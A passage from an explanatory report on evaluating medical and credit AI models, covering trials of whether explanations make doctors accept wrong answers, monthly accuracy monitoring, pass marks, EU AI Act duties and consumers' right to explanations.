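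The evidence that doctors accepted more wrong answers is fairly strong. Each group judged 300 wrong answers, which is equivalent to about 158 independent judgments if judgments by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1. The true increase could be from about 7 to 29 percentage points.

The effect on doctors' overall accuracy is much less certain. They accepted 96% of right answers without explanations and 97% with them. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would make 912 correct decisions per 1,000 patients without explanations and 903 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital that had based its pass mark on total correct decisions would have had no clear reason to hide the explanations. Half the answers in the trial were wrong, which may have made the doctors more cautious than they would be on a ward.

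The file also needs a monitoring plan. Each month, the hospital could check the true diagnoses of 200 randomly chosen patients and suspend the model if it was right about fewer than 85% of them. If the model stayed 90% accurate, this check would cause a false alarm about once in 100 months. If accuracy fell to 80%, it would have about a 95% chance of detecting the fall in the first month. But patients whom the model clears may go home without further tests, so the hospital would have to follow up with some of them to learn whether the model was right.

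All these results apply to one version of the model, so the hospital should repeat the tests after an update.

### Cost and pass marks

Few hospitals have the resources to do all of this. If explanations raise the share of wrong answers that doctors accept from 50% to 60%, a trial needs about 385 independent wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If each doctor sees ten wrong answers, with the same correlation as before, the trial needs about 73 doctors per group. Several of the experiments described earlier had 20 to 25 people per group.

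Jin and colleagues agree that trials with users are slow and expensive, so they suggest screening explanation methods by computer first and saving trials for the promising ones. The Federal Reserve guidance calls for more rigorous testing when more depends on a model, so a bank may only need to list a minor model and monitor it. A vendor could also run one good trial for all its customers.

Computer screening relies on assumptions about how people respond to explanations, and Jin and colleagues accept that it can never replace trials. A shared trial can't replace local testing either, as the differences between hospitals using the same sepsis model showed. A small hospital could run the model for a few months without showing doctors its output, which would be cheaper than a trial but would only test its accuracy.

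Regulators have not agreed on pass marks either. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists a European standard on accuracy and robustness that was still in development before the July 2026 amendment. A hospital can set its own pass marks by comparing the model with current practice. If doctors without the model are right for 84% of patients, the model has to help them raise that figure without causing them to miss more of the serious cases.

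But a hospital or vendor that sets its own pass mark can choose an easy one. Fixing the mark in advance and asking independent experts to challenge it would help. A pass mark for faithfulness is harder to set, because there is no current practice to compare it with. Every model family that Mayne and colleagues tested would, on average, fail the five-point mark in the invented file, and no study has established that five points is the right standard.

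### Models with no fixed test set

People can ask a chatbot almost anything, so no test set can represent all its uses. But a hospital can test one use by keeping the model version, instructions, patient record format and question the same, and measuring accuracy on local patients as it would for any other diagnostic model.

When a company turns a general system into a high-risk one, the European Union's amended AI Act requires the original developer to tell the company about known limitations and failures and to provide access for testing. The Act exempts developers that have clearly specified that their system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a developer may be able to avoid these duties through its terms of use.

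Testing a chatbot for a single use also leaves out much of what makes it attractive. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a chatbot may ask follow-up questions in her own words, but tests of faithfulness work best on short records with two possible answers. She may also paste a patient's record into an ordinary chatbot that nobody has tested for diagnosis.

### People who are owed reasons

Some people will want a reason for a decision even when the model performs well. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must always have a right to meaningful explanations of AI-driven decisions that affect them individually, so that they can challenge unfair or mistaken ones.

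A false reason wouldn't help someone refused a loan challenge the decision, just as it wouldn't help a defendant refused bail. But some of what she needs doesn't depend on explaining the model. The bank can tell her which information it used, how much weight the score carried and whether staff could overrule the score. She can then correct a false record or object to the procedure. The bank can also rerun her application with a higher income and tell her whether the result changes.

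She still wouldn't know everything that lowered her score, and the bank could choose to report only the changes that make it look fair. If the bank owes her reasons for the score itself but has neither a readable model nor a well-tested explanation, it should not base the decision on the model, even if its decisions about other applicants become less accurate.
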